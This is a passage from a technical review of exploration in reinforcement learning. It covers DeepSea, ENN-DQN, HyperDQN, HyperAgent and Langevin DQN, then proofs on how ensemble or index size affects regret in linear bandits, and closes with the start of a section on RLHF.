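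DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games by estimating Q with a neural network. It stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) and trains on random samples of them with the temporal-difference loss

( r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. The program updates this copy only now and then, which keeps the targets stable. DQN uses epsilon-greedy exploration.

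### DeepSea and its single rewarding path

Random actions are a poor way to explore when the useful information is many steps away. Reaching it takes deep exploration, a series of actions that make sense only together. The standard test is DeepSea, the N-by-N grid from the section on training. A program starts in the top left corner and must move right at every step to reach a reward in the bottom right corner. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N and the reward is 1, so the full path earns 0.99. Which of the two actions means "right" varies across the grid, so a network cannot succeed by repeating one action.

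In a grid of N rows, only one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences of moves earns the reward. A program that moves at random therefore needs on average 1,024 episodes to find the reward in a grid of 10 rows, about a million for 20 and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 50.

Epsilon-greedy exploration can be even slower, because the program soon learns that moving right reduces its reward. It then moves left except when it acts at random. With an epsilon of 10%, it moves right only 5% of the time and completes a 10-row path about once in 10 trillion episodes. In *Langevin DQN*, Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020) started epsilon at 0.5 and lowered it over time, which was the schedule that worked best for DQN. They still found DQN incapable of deep exploration on grids of 10 to 20 rows.

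A good explorer needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to N, because each episode can teach it to move right from one more cell on the diagonal.

### How an index produces a plan

If Q also depends on an index, the program can keep the same index for a whole episode, as in the recommendation example, so that each index gives a complete plan.

Keeping the index is not enough, because uncertainty about later states also has to affect the values of earlier actions. Suppose a program on a 10-row grid knows all the penalties but has never seen what is in the corner, and predicts a reward of z there, where z is a standard Gaussian index. The last move right is worth z − 0.001. If the program keeps moving right, the move before that is worth z − 0.002, and the first move is worth z − 0.01. The program therefore goes all the way to the corner whenever z is above 0.01, which happens in almost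 half of all episodes.

Suppose the program trains its earlier values on the average prediction for the corner, which is zero. The first move right is then worth −0.001 under every index, so the program never heads for the corner.

Because uncertainty moves backward in this way, a program can remain uncertain about an action it has taken many times. Dwaracherla and Van Roy describe a problem with four states in which a program has tried one action once and every other action very often. With one step left, only the value of that one action is uncertain. With two steps left, actions that might lead to it also have uncertain values, and with six steps left, the uncertainty has reached the state at the other end. They saw the same effect on a 10-row DeepSea. After 40 episodes, the program had passed through the cells near the starting corner many times, but their values still varied because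 some paths from there led to unexplored cells.

### ENN-DQN

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, which contained the neural bandit experiments, also introduced ENN-DQN. This program replaces the network in DQN with an epistemic neural network f. It draws one index per episode and trains with the loss

( r + γ max f⁻(s′, a′, z) − f(s, a, z) )²

where f⁻ is again an older copy. The same index appears in the prediction and the target, so each version of the network learns from its own view of the next state. A version that expects a reward in the corner passes that expectation back towards the start. The loss adds no noise to the targets. After every action, the program takes one gradient step on 128 stored transitions and 20 indices, which makes 2,560 pairs.

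The DeepMind team tested ENN-DQN on bsuite, a collection of small problems that test abilities such as exploration, memory and coping with noise. An epinet with an index of only two numbers performed about as well as large ensembles with prior functions, with orders of magnitude less computation. The methods differed most clearly on DeepSea, where only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large grids. A linear hypermodel explored better than a single network but failed on the hardest problems, while a plain ensemble and dropout behaved much like a single network.

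The possible rewards differ from problem to problem, so one scale for the prior function may not suit them all. The program therefore acted at random for its first 100 steps and used the data to rescale the prior function to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Even so, changes in the scale of the rewards hurt the epinet's performance more than that of the other methods.

Methods that made better joint predictions on the Neural Testbed again tended to make better decisions, while the quality of their single-label predictions was not strongly related to performance. These are the same six methods as in the bandit comparison, so the result is not fully independent confirmation, but bsuite's problems, unlike the testbed's, are not generated by random neural networks.

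### HyperDQN

A year earlier, *HyperDQN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) had used a hypermodel to vary Q, but only in the last layer, because training failed when the hypermodel generated every layer. The starting weights it produced were too large. In a layer with 512 inputs, ordinary starting weights are about 1/√512, or 0.04, which keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer. The hypermodel's were around 1, more than 20 times as large. Over three such layers, the signal would grow about 10,000-fold, and the gradients would explode too.

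When uncertainty is modeled only in the last layer, exact Bayesian regression works well if the features never change. In a deep network they change throughout training, so the program would repeatedly have to recompute a large matrix from its whole history, which on Atari can mean more than a million transitions with 512 features each. A hypermodel instead continues training from its current parameters.

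HyperDQN draws one index per episode and never takes random actions. When the researchers added epsilon-greedy exploration, scores fell on the game Q\*bert and elsewhere, which fits the idea that a random move can ruin a long plan. They also compared HyperDQN with other methods on 49 Atari games. The table takes each method's best score during training on each game and gives the median across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert.

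| Method | How it explores | Frames of play | Median best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Random actions | 200 million | 93% |
| OPIQ | Bonuses for unfamiliar actions | 20 million | 37% |
| OB2I | Bonuses for uncertain actions | 20 million | 50% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Ensemble | 20 million | 82% |
| NoisyNet | Learned noise in the weights | 20 million | 91% |
| HyperDQN | Last-layer hypermodel | 20 million | 110% |

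HyperDQN outperformed DQN using a tenth of the experience. But its lead over NoisyNet was much smaller, and nothing in NoisyNet's design ensures that its noise resembles a posterior, so a good estimate of uncertainty may not be essential on most of these games.

HyperDQN failed on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Li and colleagues point out that the network then gets little feedback for learning features. This is a serious problem for a last-layer method, which cannot vary the features.

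### The HyperAgent algorithm

Two of the HyperDQN researchers, Yingru Li and Zhi-Quan Luo, simplified the design with new colleagues in HyperAgent (2024). Its value function is a last-layer linear hypermodel plus a prior function:

f(s, a, z) = φ(s)·(bₐ + Bₐz) + p(s, a, z)

Here φ(s) is the vector of features for state s, and each action a has its own vector bₐ and matrix Bₐ. The prior function p has the same form but uses its own fixed random features. With the 256 features and four-number index used for Atari, each Bₐ has only 1,024 entries. HyperAgent drops a term from HyperDQN that depended on the index but not on the state.

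As in the regression method described earlier, the program stores a random vector c with each transition and shifts the target by σ c·z. The perturbed temporal-difference loss is

( r + σ c·z + γ max f⁻(s′, a′, z′) − f(s, a, z) )²

The new element is the separate index z′ for the next state.

Li and colleagues explain z′ with a version of HyperAgent that stores values in a table instead of a network. At the start of each episode, the program draws a separate index for each state and keeps these indices fixed while it recalculates the table. Each value receives a random shift, which is larger for less familiar actions, and the recalculation carries the shifts back to earlier states. The resulting plan is still coherent even though each state has its own index, because the value of the first move already includes the shifts from later states.

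By contrast, the network version by default acts on one index for the whole episode and draws a fresh z′ for every target. Training averages over these draws, so the spread at the next state cannot pass directly back to the earlier state. Some of the uncertainty still has an effect because the target uses the maximum of the predicted action values. If two actions have independent, normally distributed predicted values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger is 0.56 on average. An uncertain state therefore raises the average value of the actions that lead to it, much as an exploration bonus would.

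In tests on DeepSea, drawing indices per state or per episode made almost no difference. Using the same index in the prediction and the target, as ENN-DQN and HyperDQN do, gave better results than HyperAgent's separate indices. Separate indices make the mathematics tractable and support HyperAgent's regret theorem.

### HyperAgent on DeepSea

Li and colleagues counted a DeepSea grid as solved when the average return over 100 test episodes reached 0.99, and they allowed up to 10,000 episodes. HyperAgent solved grids of up to 120 by 120, and the number of episodes it needed grew linearly with the grid's side length. An agent moving at random would need about 10³⁶ episodes on the largest grid.

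The other methods did much worse in these tests. A hypermodel for the whole network failed even on grids of size 20, and an epinet failed above size 30. An ensemble of 16 networks with prior functions did better than an ensemble of four but could not solve the large grids. HyperDQN also did poorly.

These failures conflict with DeepMind's results, in which the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large bsuite grids of up to 50 rows. Different settings are the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues trained all the network designs they compared with HyperAgent's settings, which may not suit an epinet that is sensitive to its prior scale. Their epinet also took the raw state, a list of N² numbers, as an extra input, so it grew quickly with grid size. At size 20, HyperAgent had only 5% as many parameters. The tests show that HyperAgent's design scales easily to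 large grids, but they don't show that an epinet can't explore them.

HyperAgent's success does not seem to come from an accurate posterior. With an index of four numbers, two stored random vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.5, far from the zero that the theory for long indices assumes. The noise level σ was 0.0001, whereas the regret theorem requires it to be more than twice the number of steps in an episode. Changing σ had little effect. Small noise is reasonable in DeepSea because its outcomes are not random, but the prior function must then supply nearly all the disagreement.

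A longer index did not always perform better. An index of one number failed on grids of size 30 and above, and adding a few more numbers fixed this. But an index of 16 numbers also performed poorly when the program sampled its usual 20 indices per training step. Sampling more indices helped but required more computation.

Li and colleagues also tried a more optimistic rule, which draws five indices and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It beat ordinary HyperAgent on DeepSea but made no significant difference on Atari.

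### How much of the Atari gain comes from tuning

Li and colleagues compared HyperAgent with Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of DQN, on Atari games. They ran their own DDQN with the same settings and network as HyperAgent, apart from the last layer. The table gives scores across 26 games after two million steps, scaled so that human performance is 1. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores.

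| Program | Interquartile mean | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DDQN | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| DDQN with HyperAgent's settings | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| HyperAgent | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.97 |

Better settings alone raised the interquartile mean from standard DDQN's 0.13 to 0.70, and the hypermodel with its exploration method raised it to 1.22. Comparing 1.22 with 0.13 therefore greatly overstates what the hypermodel contributes, because tuning accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. Tuning accounts for only about a third of the gain in the mean. The standard DDQN scores come from the early part of runs of 200 million frames, so its settings were probably not meant for fast learning.

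The comparison with 0.70 is much fairer, and the remaining gain is large. The comparison may still slightly favor HyperAgent, since the researchers chose the settings for HyperAgent and DDQN might do better with its own. Some of the gain may also come from something other than exploration. HyperAgent also improved a lot on standard DDQN in games that are easy to explore, where training many versions of the last layer may have helped the network learn.

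HyperAgent outscored an ensemble with prior functions and three other methods in seven of the eight games that Li and colleagues selected as the hardest to explore. However, it reached human level in only one of six Atari games well known for their sparse rewards.

| Game | Random play | Human | HyperAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Gravitar | 173 | 3,351 | 630 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 164 |
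| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | −11 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 172 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 941 |

Two million steps is little training for such games. Even so, the success on DeepSea does not carry over to them. In DeepSea, the program receives its exact position in the grid, while an Atari program has to learn from pixels what counts as a new place. Li and colleagues' tables cover 55 games but leave out Montezuma's Revenge, where HyperDQN had failed.

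HyperAgent needed about 1.5 million steps to reach human level on Atari, compared with about 10 million for standard DDQN, but more data-efficient programs already existed when it appeared. EfficientZero (2021), which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, and BBF (2023), a heavily extended DQN, both reach about that level in roughly 100,000 steps, or two hours of play. HyperAgent's advantage over BBF is that it is smaller, with about one-twentieth as many parameters. BBF explores with plain epsilon-greedy, so on typical Atari games better training can make up for crude exploration. Li and colleagues compared HyperAgent with no methods later than early 2024, so their results don't show how it ranks among current ones.

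ENN-DQN, HyperDQN and HyperAgent all build on DQN. Li and colleagues expect a hypermodel to work equally well in actor-critic programs, which train a separate network to choose actions, but did not test this.

### Langevin methods: noise instead of an index

Dwaracherla and Van Roy's Langevin DQN explores without an index. It trains a single network by Langevin sampling, the noisy gradient descent from the Neural Testbed comparison:

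Δθ = −α ∇ℒ + √(2α/n) ε

Here α is the step size, ℒ is the average loss plus a small penalty, n is the number of stored transitions and ε is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The network at the start of each episode serves as an approximate posterior sample. This takes no more storage than DQN, but the network needs many updates to move far enough between episodes. On a 10-row DeepSea, more updates per step cut the median learning time to as few as 90 episodes. In the runs used to map uncertainty on that grid, the Langevin program made 250 updates per step and HyperAgent made one, although each HyperAgent update uses 20 indices. Five Langevin networks solved more grids than one for the same total computation, but this reintroduces an ensemble. Li and colleagues report that HyperAgent scored higher than a later Langevin program on all eight hard Atari games, using the same settings for every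 game, whereas the Langevin program needed tuning for each.

### Exploring for variety: GFlowNets

Epistemic neural networks can also help a program that looks for many good answers instead of one. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step, for example by assembling a molecule from fragments. It learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, so an object with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1. In practice, GFlowNets often keep producing the first good objects they find and miss others.

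Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, added an epinet to the network that chooses each step in a GFlowNet. They tested it on grids with high rewards near the corners and almost none elsewhere. On an 8-by-8 grid, the GFlowNet with an epinet found all four rewarding regions within 100,000 attempts, while an ordinary GFlowNet found only those near its starting corner. On a 16-by-16 grid with 32,000 attempts, the version with an epinet did about as badly as the ordinary one.

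A modified epinet did find all four regions there. It picks one of its prior networks at random instead of weighting them by the index. In the published pseudocode, it makes a new choice at every step, and the learned part has no information about that choice, so it cannot cancel the chosen network's output as it would in an ordinary epinet. Some of the extra exploration may be randomness that more data would not remove.

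The advantage was small on larger grids. On a 64-by-64 grid, the distance between the learned and correct distributions was 10% lower with the modified epinet than without one, and on a 128-by-128 grid it was 6% lower.

Muhammad and Lahlou also trained a small transformer to generate strings of balanced brackets, and counted the distinct valid strings among 16,000 samples. Of the 1,430 valid strings of length 16, the transformer found 260 with an ordinary epinet and 207 without one. At length 32, it found 135 with the epinet and 120 without. The paper gives no error ranges for these counts, so the difference at length 32 could be due to chance.

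## What has been proved about ensemble size and regret

Most of the exploring programs described so far used an index of two to 30 numbers, or an ensemble of at most a few hundred networks, and their designers chose these sizes by experiment. Proofs can establish how large an index or ensemble must be to explore about as well as exact Thompson sampling. Nearly all of these proofs concern linear bandits, in which each action is a list of d features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A method that failed on linear bandits would be hard to trust on neural networks, even though linear bandits don't need an approximation because their exact posterior is easy to compute.

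The proofs bound how regret grows with the number of decisions, T. If regret grows in proportion to √T rather than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

### How past noise affects later data

The training method described earlier stores a random unit vector c with each observation. In the worked example with four observations, the spread of the predictions was correct on average because the vectors did not affect which data the program had. But an exploring program chooses actions according to the current spread, which depends on past vectors, so those vectors affect what it observes next.

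Suppose a program has pulled an arm four times and the arm's variance happens to come out as 0.1 instead of 0.2. The program may then abandon the arm because it looks better understood than it is, and the error remains. If the variance had come out as 0.3, the program would probably have pulled the arm again, and later vectors could have corrected the error. The variance is therefore too small on average among arms abandoned after four pulls.

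Drawing new vectors for all past observations before every decision would remove the problem. But over 10,000 decisions, the program would have to draw about 50 million vectors instead of 10,000, and refit the model each time.

The usual tool for analysing such vectors is a random-projection result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It applies to a sum Σ xᵢcᵢ, where the xᵢ are a long list of numbers and the cᵢ are random unit vectors with M entries each. The lemma shows that the squared length of this sum is probably close to Σ xᵢ², even if M is much smaller than the length of the list. The standard proofs assume that the numbers are fixed before the vectors are drawn, but in a bandit the numbers describe the program's actions, which depend on earlier vectors.

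One could instead require the approximation to hold for every possible sequence of actions. With K actions there are K to the power T sequences, and M must grow with the logarithm of that number, T ln K, so the index would need to grow as fast as the data.

### Random projection with adaptive data

Li (2024), in *Probability Tools for Sequential Random Projection*, proved a version of the lemma that allows each number to depend on everything that came before it. At each step, the program first chooses xₜ and only then draws cₜ, uniformly from all directions. Let x₀ be a fixed starting value, b the largest possible value of xₜ², ε the tolerance and δ the allowed probability of failure. If

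M ≥ (16(1 + ε)/ε²) · ( ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + bT/x₀²) )

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step t up to T:

(1 − ε) Σ xᵢ² ≤ ‖Σ xᵢcᵢ‖² ≤ (1 + ε) Σ xᵢ²

Both sums run from 0 to t. For a tolerance of 50%, a 1% chance of failure and b = x₀² = 1, M must be at least about 1,330 for 10,000 steps and about 1,770 for a million. If the numbers were fixed in advance, the standard lemma would give the same order of growth, so allowing them to depend on the past increases the required M by only a constant factor.

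The proof follows the error Yₜ, the difference between the squared length and its target. Since cₜ has length 1, each step changes the error by

Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁ = 2xₜ cₜ · (x₀c₀ + … + xₜ₋₁cₜ₋₁)

No matter how the program chose xₜ, the new vector is equally likely to push the error up or down. But the size of the push depends on the length of the sum so far, so one large error makes further large errors more likely. Li therefore follows the process only until the error first exceeds the tolerance. Until then, the sum has a limited length, which also limits each push. A bound for sums of such balanced random steps then shows that the error probably never exceeds the tolerance.

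### HyperAgent: tracking separate variances

The analysis of HyperAgent uses this theorem. In the version that stores values in a table, each combination of a state and an action has a vector m, and its predicted value varies with the index z through the product m·z. After n visits,

m = σ ( √β c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ ) / (n + β)

where σ is the noise level and β the weight given to the prior. The target variance is σ²/(n + β), and the actual variance is the squared length of m. Li's theorem applies with x₀ = √β, and with xᵢ equal to 1 at each visit to this combination and 0 at every other step.

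Li and colleagues conclude that every variance stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its target throughout learning, with probability at least 1 − δ, if M is of the order of

ln(SAT/δ) / ε²

for S states, A actions and T steps in total. The size of the problem enters only through a logarithm, so doubling the number of states adds a constant to the required index length.

The regret analysis needs only ε = 0.5. For example, after 97 visits with β = 3, the target standard deviation is 0.1σ, and the lemma guarantees a value between about 0.07σ and 0.12σ. The formula's constants would still require an index of more than 1,000 numbers, whereas HyperAgent used an index of four numbers on Atari.

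### Ensemble++: tracking a whole covariance matrix

In a linear bandit, an observation of one action also gives information about others. A program must therefore track a covariance matrix and not just separate variances. The linear version of Ensemble++ keeps three things: an estimate μ of the d unknown weights, their exact posterior covariance Σ, and a matrix A with d rows and M columns. It draws an index z, computes the weights μ + Az, and takes the action that is best under them. If the action's features are xₜ, the reward is yₜ and the reward noise has variance 1, the update is

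Σₜ⁻¹ = Σₜ₋₁⁻¹ + xₜxₜᵀ

μₜ = Σₜ ( Σₜ₋₁⁻¹ μₜ₋₁ + xₜyₜ )

Aₜ = Σₜ ( Σₜ₋₁⁻¹ Aₜ₋₁ + xₜcₜᵀ )

The inverse covariance measures how much information the program has about the weights in each direction, and the first line adds the information from the new observation. In the second line, Σₜ₋₁⁻¹μₜ₋₁ is the evidence from earlier rewards, xₜyₜ is the new evidence, and multiplying their sum by Σₜ gives an estimate of the weights. The third line does the same with random noise in place of rewards. Σₜ₋₁⁻¹Aₜ₋₁ recovers the earlier noise, xₜcₜᵀ adds xₜ times a new random number to each column, and multiplying by Σₜ shrinks the result as information accumulates.

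With a single feature that always equals 1 and a prior variance of 1, the third line reduces to

Aₜ = (A₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ) / (t + 1)

which is the running average from the worked example.

If all the noise vectors were at right angles, AₜAₜᵀ would equal Σₜ exactly. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

½ Σₜ ≼ AₜAₜᵀ ≼ (3/2) Σₜ for every t up to T

if M is of the order of d ln(T/δ). The inequality means that the variance of every possible action's predicted reward stays within 50% of the exact value. The factor d appears because the guarantee must hold in every direction. The proof checks a fine grid of directions, the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and M grows with the logarithm of that number.

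For 50 features, 10,000 decisions, a prior variance of 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the full formula gives an M of about 223,000, whereas eight columns were enough in the simulations described earlier. The lemma correctly predicts how M grows with d, but not how large M needs to be.

The linear version doesn't save computation either. Each update takes on the order of d²M operations, or d³ ln T at the proven size, compared with d³ for exact Thompson sampling, and the program has to keep the exact covariance anyway. The proof is useful because the same idea works in a neural network, where the exact covariance is unavailable and gradient descent replaces the formulas.

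### From a flawed proof to small ensembles

The first theorem about ensemble size came with ensemble sampling itself. Lu and Van Roy stated that if the number of models satisfies

M ≥ (4K/ε²) ln(4KT/ε³)

then the regret exceeds that of Thompson sampling by at most εΔT, where Δ is the difference between the best and worst average rewards. They dealt with adaptive choices by counting how often the program had taken each action, since the order doesn't affect the posterior. Ten actions and 1,000 decisions allow 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences but at most about 10³⁰ sets of counts.

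This led to the early claim that an ensemble needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of decisions. Even as stated, the claim was limited, because for a fixed ε the extra loss still grows in proportion to T. To keep the extra loss near √T, ε must shrink like 1/√T, and M then grows roughly as KT.

The proof also contained a mistake, which Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) describe in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*. Its last step equates the regret of Thompson sampling with the regret Thompson sampling would have if it chose actions using the data collected by ensemble sampling. But Thompson sampling would have collected different data. If the ensemble has never tried a good arm, Thompson sampling may also choose badly when given the ensemble's data, although it would have tried that arm had it collected its own data.

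Qin and colleagues replaced the argument with one that compares two probability distributions at each step: the ensemble's distribution over actions and the posterior distribution of the best action. Up to constants, their bound is

Regret(T) ≤ √(dT H) + T √( K ln(6TM) / M )

where H, the entropy of the best action under the prior, is at most ln K. (The constant in the second term can itself grow slowly with d or K.) The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second is the cost of having only M models. The second term is no larger than the first, apart from logarithmic factors, once M reaches about KT/d. With 100 actions, 10 features and 10,000 decisions, this requires 100,000 models, or ten per decision. The result was the first rigorous one, but it did not justify ensembles of practical size. It is also a Bayesian bound, an average over problems drawn from the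 prior, whereas the later linear-bandit results hold for any fixed set of true weights.

In 2023 Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári reduced the required number of models to about d ln T, even for infinitely many actions, by randomly flipping the sign of the chosen model's noise. Their regret bound was d^(5/2)√T, a factor of d worse than the d^(3/2)√T known for Thompson sampling. Lee and Oh achieved the d^(3/2)√T rate in 2024, but with about K ln T models, where K is the number of actions. This is impractical when K is large, and a grid fine enough to represent a continuous set of actions has a number of points exponential in d.

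### Where the extra factor of d came from

Ensemble++ reached the Thompson sampling rate with about d ln T columns, and its regret theorem helps to explain the factor of d in the 2023 bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem gives regret of

(ρ/p) · d√T

Here ρ measures how far the sampled predictions can be from the average, and a sampled model is optimistic with probability at least p. A model is optimistic if the highest reward it predicts for any action is at least the reward that the best action actually gives. Optimism prevents the program from settling on a mediocre action, because the program either does well by acting on the optimistic prediction or learns from the error.

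A Gaussian index combines all the columns, and p is then at least about 0.086 for any M. If the index selects one column or its opposite, as a symmetrised ensemble does, the proof guarantees only that one of the 2M possibilities is optimistic, so the guaranteed value of p is 1/(2M). In both cases ρ is at most of order √M. With M roughly equal to d, the Gaussian index gives a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T, while selecting a single column gives d^(5/2)√T, the 2023 rate.

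This extra factor came from the proof, not the algorithm. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, showed that a plain ensemble of about d ln T models also achieves a regret bound of d^(3/2)√T. They proved that at every step, and in every direction, at least a tenth of the models have enough noise to make them optimistic.

In any one direction u, the noise of model j is a sum of terms (u·xₛ)ξ, where ξ is a new Gaussian number for each model and step. All the models train on the same actions, so they share the same u·xₛ. Janz and colleagues show that these sums behave exactly like independent Brownian motions (continuous random walks) observed at time Σ(u·xₛ)². The program's choices affect only when the walks are observed. It is then enough to show that at least a tenth of the walks stay above a slowly rising boundary at all relevant times.

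The proof uses very large constants. It requires at least 2,000 d ln(T/δ) models, which is about 1.4 million for 50 features, 10,000 decisions and a 1% chance of failure. It also multiplies the noise by up to about 700 in this case. Proofs that must hold for any true weights usually increase the noise somewhat, but no practical program explores this much. Even without the constants, d^(3/2)√T is smaller than T only after d³ decisions, which is 125,000 for 50 features.

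### How small can an ensemble be?

Janz and colleagues also proved that if the actions are all the vectors of length at most 1 and the ensemble has at most d/2 models, then for some true weights the regret is at least T/4 at every T, with probability at least one half.

Before any data arrive, the action with the highest predicted reward under each model points in the direction of that model's random starting weights. Training only adds multiples of the chosen actions to the models' weights, so every later action is also a combination of the starting directions. With at most d/2 models, all the program's actions therefore lie in a subspace with at most half the dimensions. If much of the true weight vector lies outside that subspace, the program never finds the best action.

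The same argument applies to linear Ensemble++, since random combinations of its M columns also stay within the columns' span. Its success with eight columns and 50 features is consistent with this. The program in that simulation chose from 10,000 fixed actions pointing in random directions, so almost every action it took led outside the starting subspace.

Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, came closer to the limit by redrawing the noise of all the models whenever the information in some direction has more than doubled since the last redraw. This reduces the required number of models from about d ln T to about d ln d + d ln ln T.

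In the earlier proof, the dependence on T comes mainly from the grid of directions, which must become finer as data accumulate. If the information at most doubles between redraws, the same grid is fine enough for any T. The proof must still cover every redraw, but there are few. With 30 features, 10,000 decisions and the proof's settings, the redraws divide the decisions into at most 72 periods.

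In a simulation of this size, Hwang and Oh's program with 178 models had about the same regret as the plain ensemble with 553, and took 0.18 seconds instead of 0.26. Both ensemble sizes come from the formulas without their large constants.

The table lists the results without logarithmic factors in the regret. The example assumes 50 features, 10,000 actions and 10,000 decisions, and ignores constants. For the first two rows, the example gives the ensemble size needed for regret of order √T.

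| Result | Method | Models or columns needed | Example | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy, 2017 (flawed proof) | Plain ensemble | KT | 100 million | Thompson sampling's plus order √T |
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | Plain ensemble | KT/d | 2 million | √(dT ln K), averaged over the prior |
| Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023 | Ensemble with random signs | d ln T | 460 | d^(5/2)√T |
| Lee and Oh, 2024 | Plain ensemble | K ln T | 92,000 | d^(3/2)√T |
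| Li and colleagues (Ensemble++) | Random combinations | d ln T | 460 | d^(3/2)√T, or d√(T ln K) for K actions |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | Plain ensemble | d ln T | 460 | d^(3/2)√T |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | Ensemble with redrawn noise | d ln d + d ln ln T | 310 | d^(3/2)√T, or d√(T ln K) for K actions |
| Lower limit from Janz and colleagues | Plain ensemble | More than d/2 | More than 25 | Order T for smaller ensembles, in the worst case |

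Some later papers quote different sizes for the first two rows. The sizes here follow from the formulas in the original papers.

### What random combinations still offer

Since the 2026 results, random combinations have had no advantage over plain ensembles for general sets of actions. Both achieve d^(3/2)√T regret and need about d ln T models (for ensembles) or columns (for random combinations). Ensembles need fewer models if the noise is redrawn.

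When the number of actions K is finite, random combinations keep one advantage, a regret rate of d√(T ln K), which is smaller than d^(3/2)√T if K is less than about eᵈ. With 50 features and 10,000 actions, it is smaller by a factor of about 2.3. Ensemble++ achieves this rate without redrawing its stored noise, because it draws a new Gaussian index for every decision. Given the current matrix A, the random part of each action's predicted reward is Gaussian with nearly the right spread, so the largest of the K deviations is only about √(ln K) times the spread. This argument fails for a plain ensemble, which reuses a fixed set of models whose noise has already influenced the data.

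Hwang and Oh obtain the same rate for ensembles by redrawing the noise, if the sets of available actions do not depend on the program's choices. They say theirs is the first guarantee for ensemble sampling that achieves both rates, but they don't mention Ensemble++, which had already achieved both with random combinations.

Redrawing noise is also harder outside linear bandits. It requires a square root of the exact inverse covariance matrix, which is practical to compute for a linear model but not for a large neural network. The alternative is to draw new noise for all the stored data and retrain the network. Drawing a new index takes almost no computation in either case. In the simulations, combining columns helped most when there were two or four, far fewer than any of the upper bounds require, so the theory does not explain this benefit.

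### HyperAgent's regret theorem

HyperAgent's theorem covers reinforcement learning, where the program must also plan ahead. It applies to a table of values for problems with the following properties:

- Each episode lasts exactly H steps, with S possible states at each step and A actions.
- The program knows the rewards but not the probabilities of moving from one state to another.
- Nature draws those probabilities from a prior distribution of a standard form, and the regret is an average over this prior.

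The settings must also meet certain conditions. The prior weight β must be at least 3, the noise level σ at least √6 H, and the initial value of every action at least H. If no step pays more than 1, this means that the program starts out expecting the highest possible total. With an index length of the order of ln(SAHJ), the expected regret over J episodes is at most

18 H² √( βSAJ ln(1 + SAHJ) ) · ln(1 + J/(SA))

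where each logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound is H²√(SAJ), the same rate as the best earlier bounds for comparable randomised methods. One of those methods, randomised least-squares value iteration, draws new noise for its whole history in every episode, so its computation grows with the data. HyperAgent takes on the order of S²A + SAM operations per step. The first term is for planning with the table, and the second is for the index, whose length M grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

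The bound grows polynomially with episode length, whereas random exploration can take exponentially long. But the bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. For a problem with the dimensions of a 10-row DeepSea grid, with S = 10 and β = 3, the bound falls below one unit of reward per episode only after about 4.6 trillion episodes, while random play finds the reward in that grid after about 1,000 episodes.

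The proof also assumes that the program solves its training problem exactly in every episode and gives each state its own index. The Atari version does neither, and its noise is far below the level the theorem requires.

### The gap for neural networks

None of these bounds covers an epinet, or a hypermodel trained by gradient descent on features that the network is still learning. The tracking proofs for Ensemble++ and HyperAgent rely on fixed features. In the update for A, each term xₛcₛᵀ is valid only while xₛ stays the same. If training changes the features, the accumulated noise no longer matches them, and nobody has shown that further gradient steps correct this quickly enough. An epinet's predictions also need not be Gaussian, so a matrix like A cannot fully describe their spread.

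Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) narrow the gap for ensembles in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They first extend the theory to generalised linear models, including the logistic model for yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. For a fixed set of K actions, they prove regret of about d^(3/2)√T + d⁴ with an ensemble whose size again grows logarithmically with T. The d⁴ term comes from an initial exploration phase of at least that order, or 160,000 decisions for 20 features, although their own experiment with 20 features used 500.

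Their second theorem covers separate neural networks trained by gradient descent, and it accounts for the error from stopping training early. All the networks start from the same weights and differ only in the noise added to their rewards. With about K ln T networks, the regret is at most of order

d̃^(3/2) √T

where d̃, the effective dimension, measures how many independent directions the network can distinguish among the available actions. It can be as large as K, and the bound is then worse than the known bounds for methods that learn about each action separately.

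The networks must also be extremely wide. With the other settings fixed, the required width grows roughly as T¹³, so T = 10,000 decisions requires at least 10⁵² units per layer, compared with 20 in the experiments. At the required width, training barely changes the features, so each network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. The theorem therefore covers gradient descent but not feature learning. It also applies only to full ensembles, which excludes single networks with an added index.

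Hwang and Oh, like Janz and colleagues, leave nonlinear models to future work. Wen and colleagues' regret bound, which this report discusses along with joint predictions, applies to any kind of network, but it assumes that joint predictions over thousands of outcomes are accurate. No theorem shows that training an epinet or a hypermodel produces predictions that accurate.

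## Learning human preferences for language models

Companies usually adapt language models to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices how to score answers. Training then updates the language model, called the policy in this role, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

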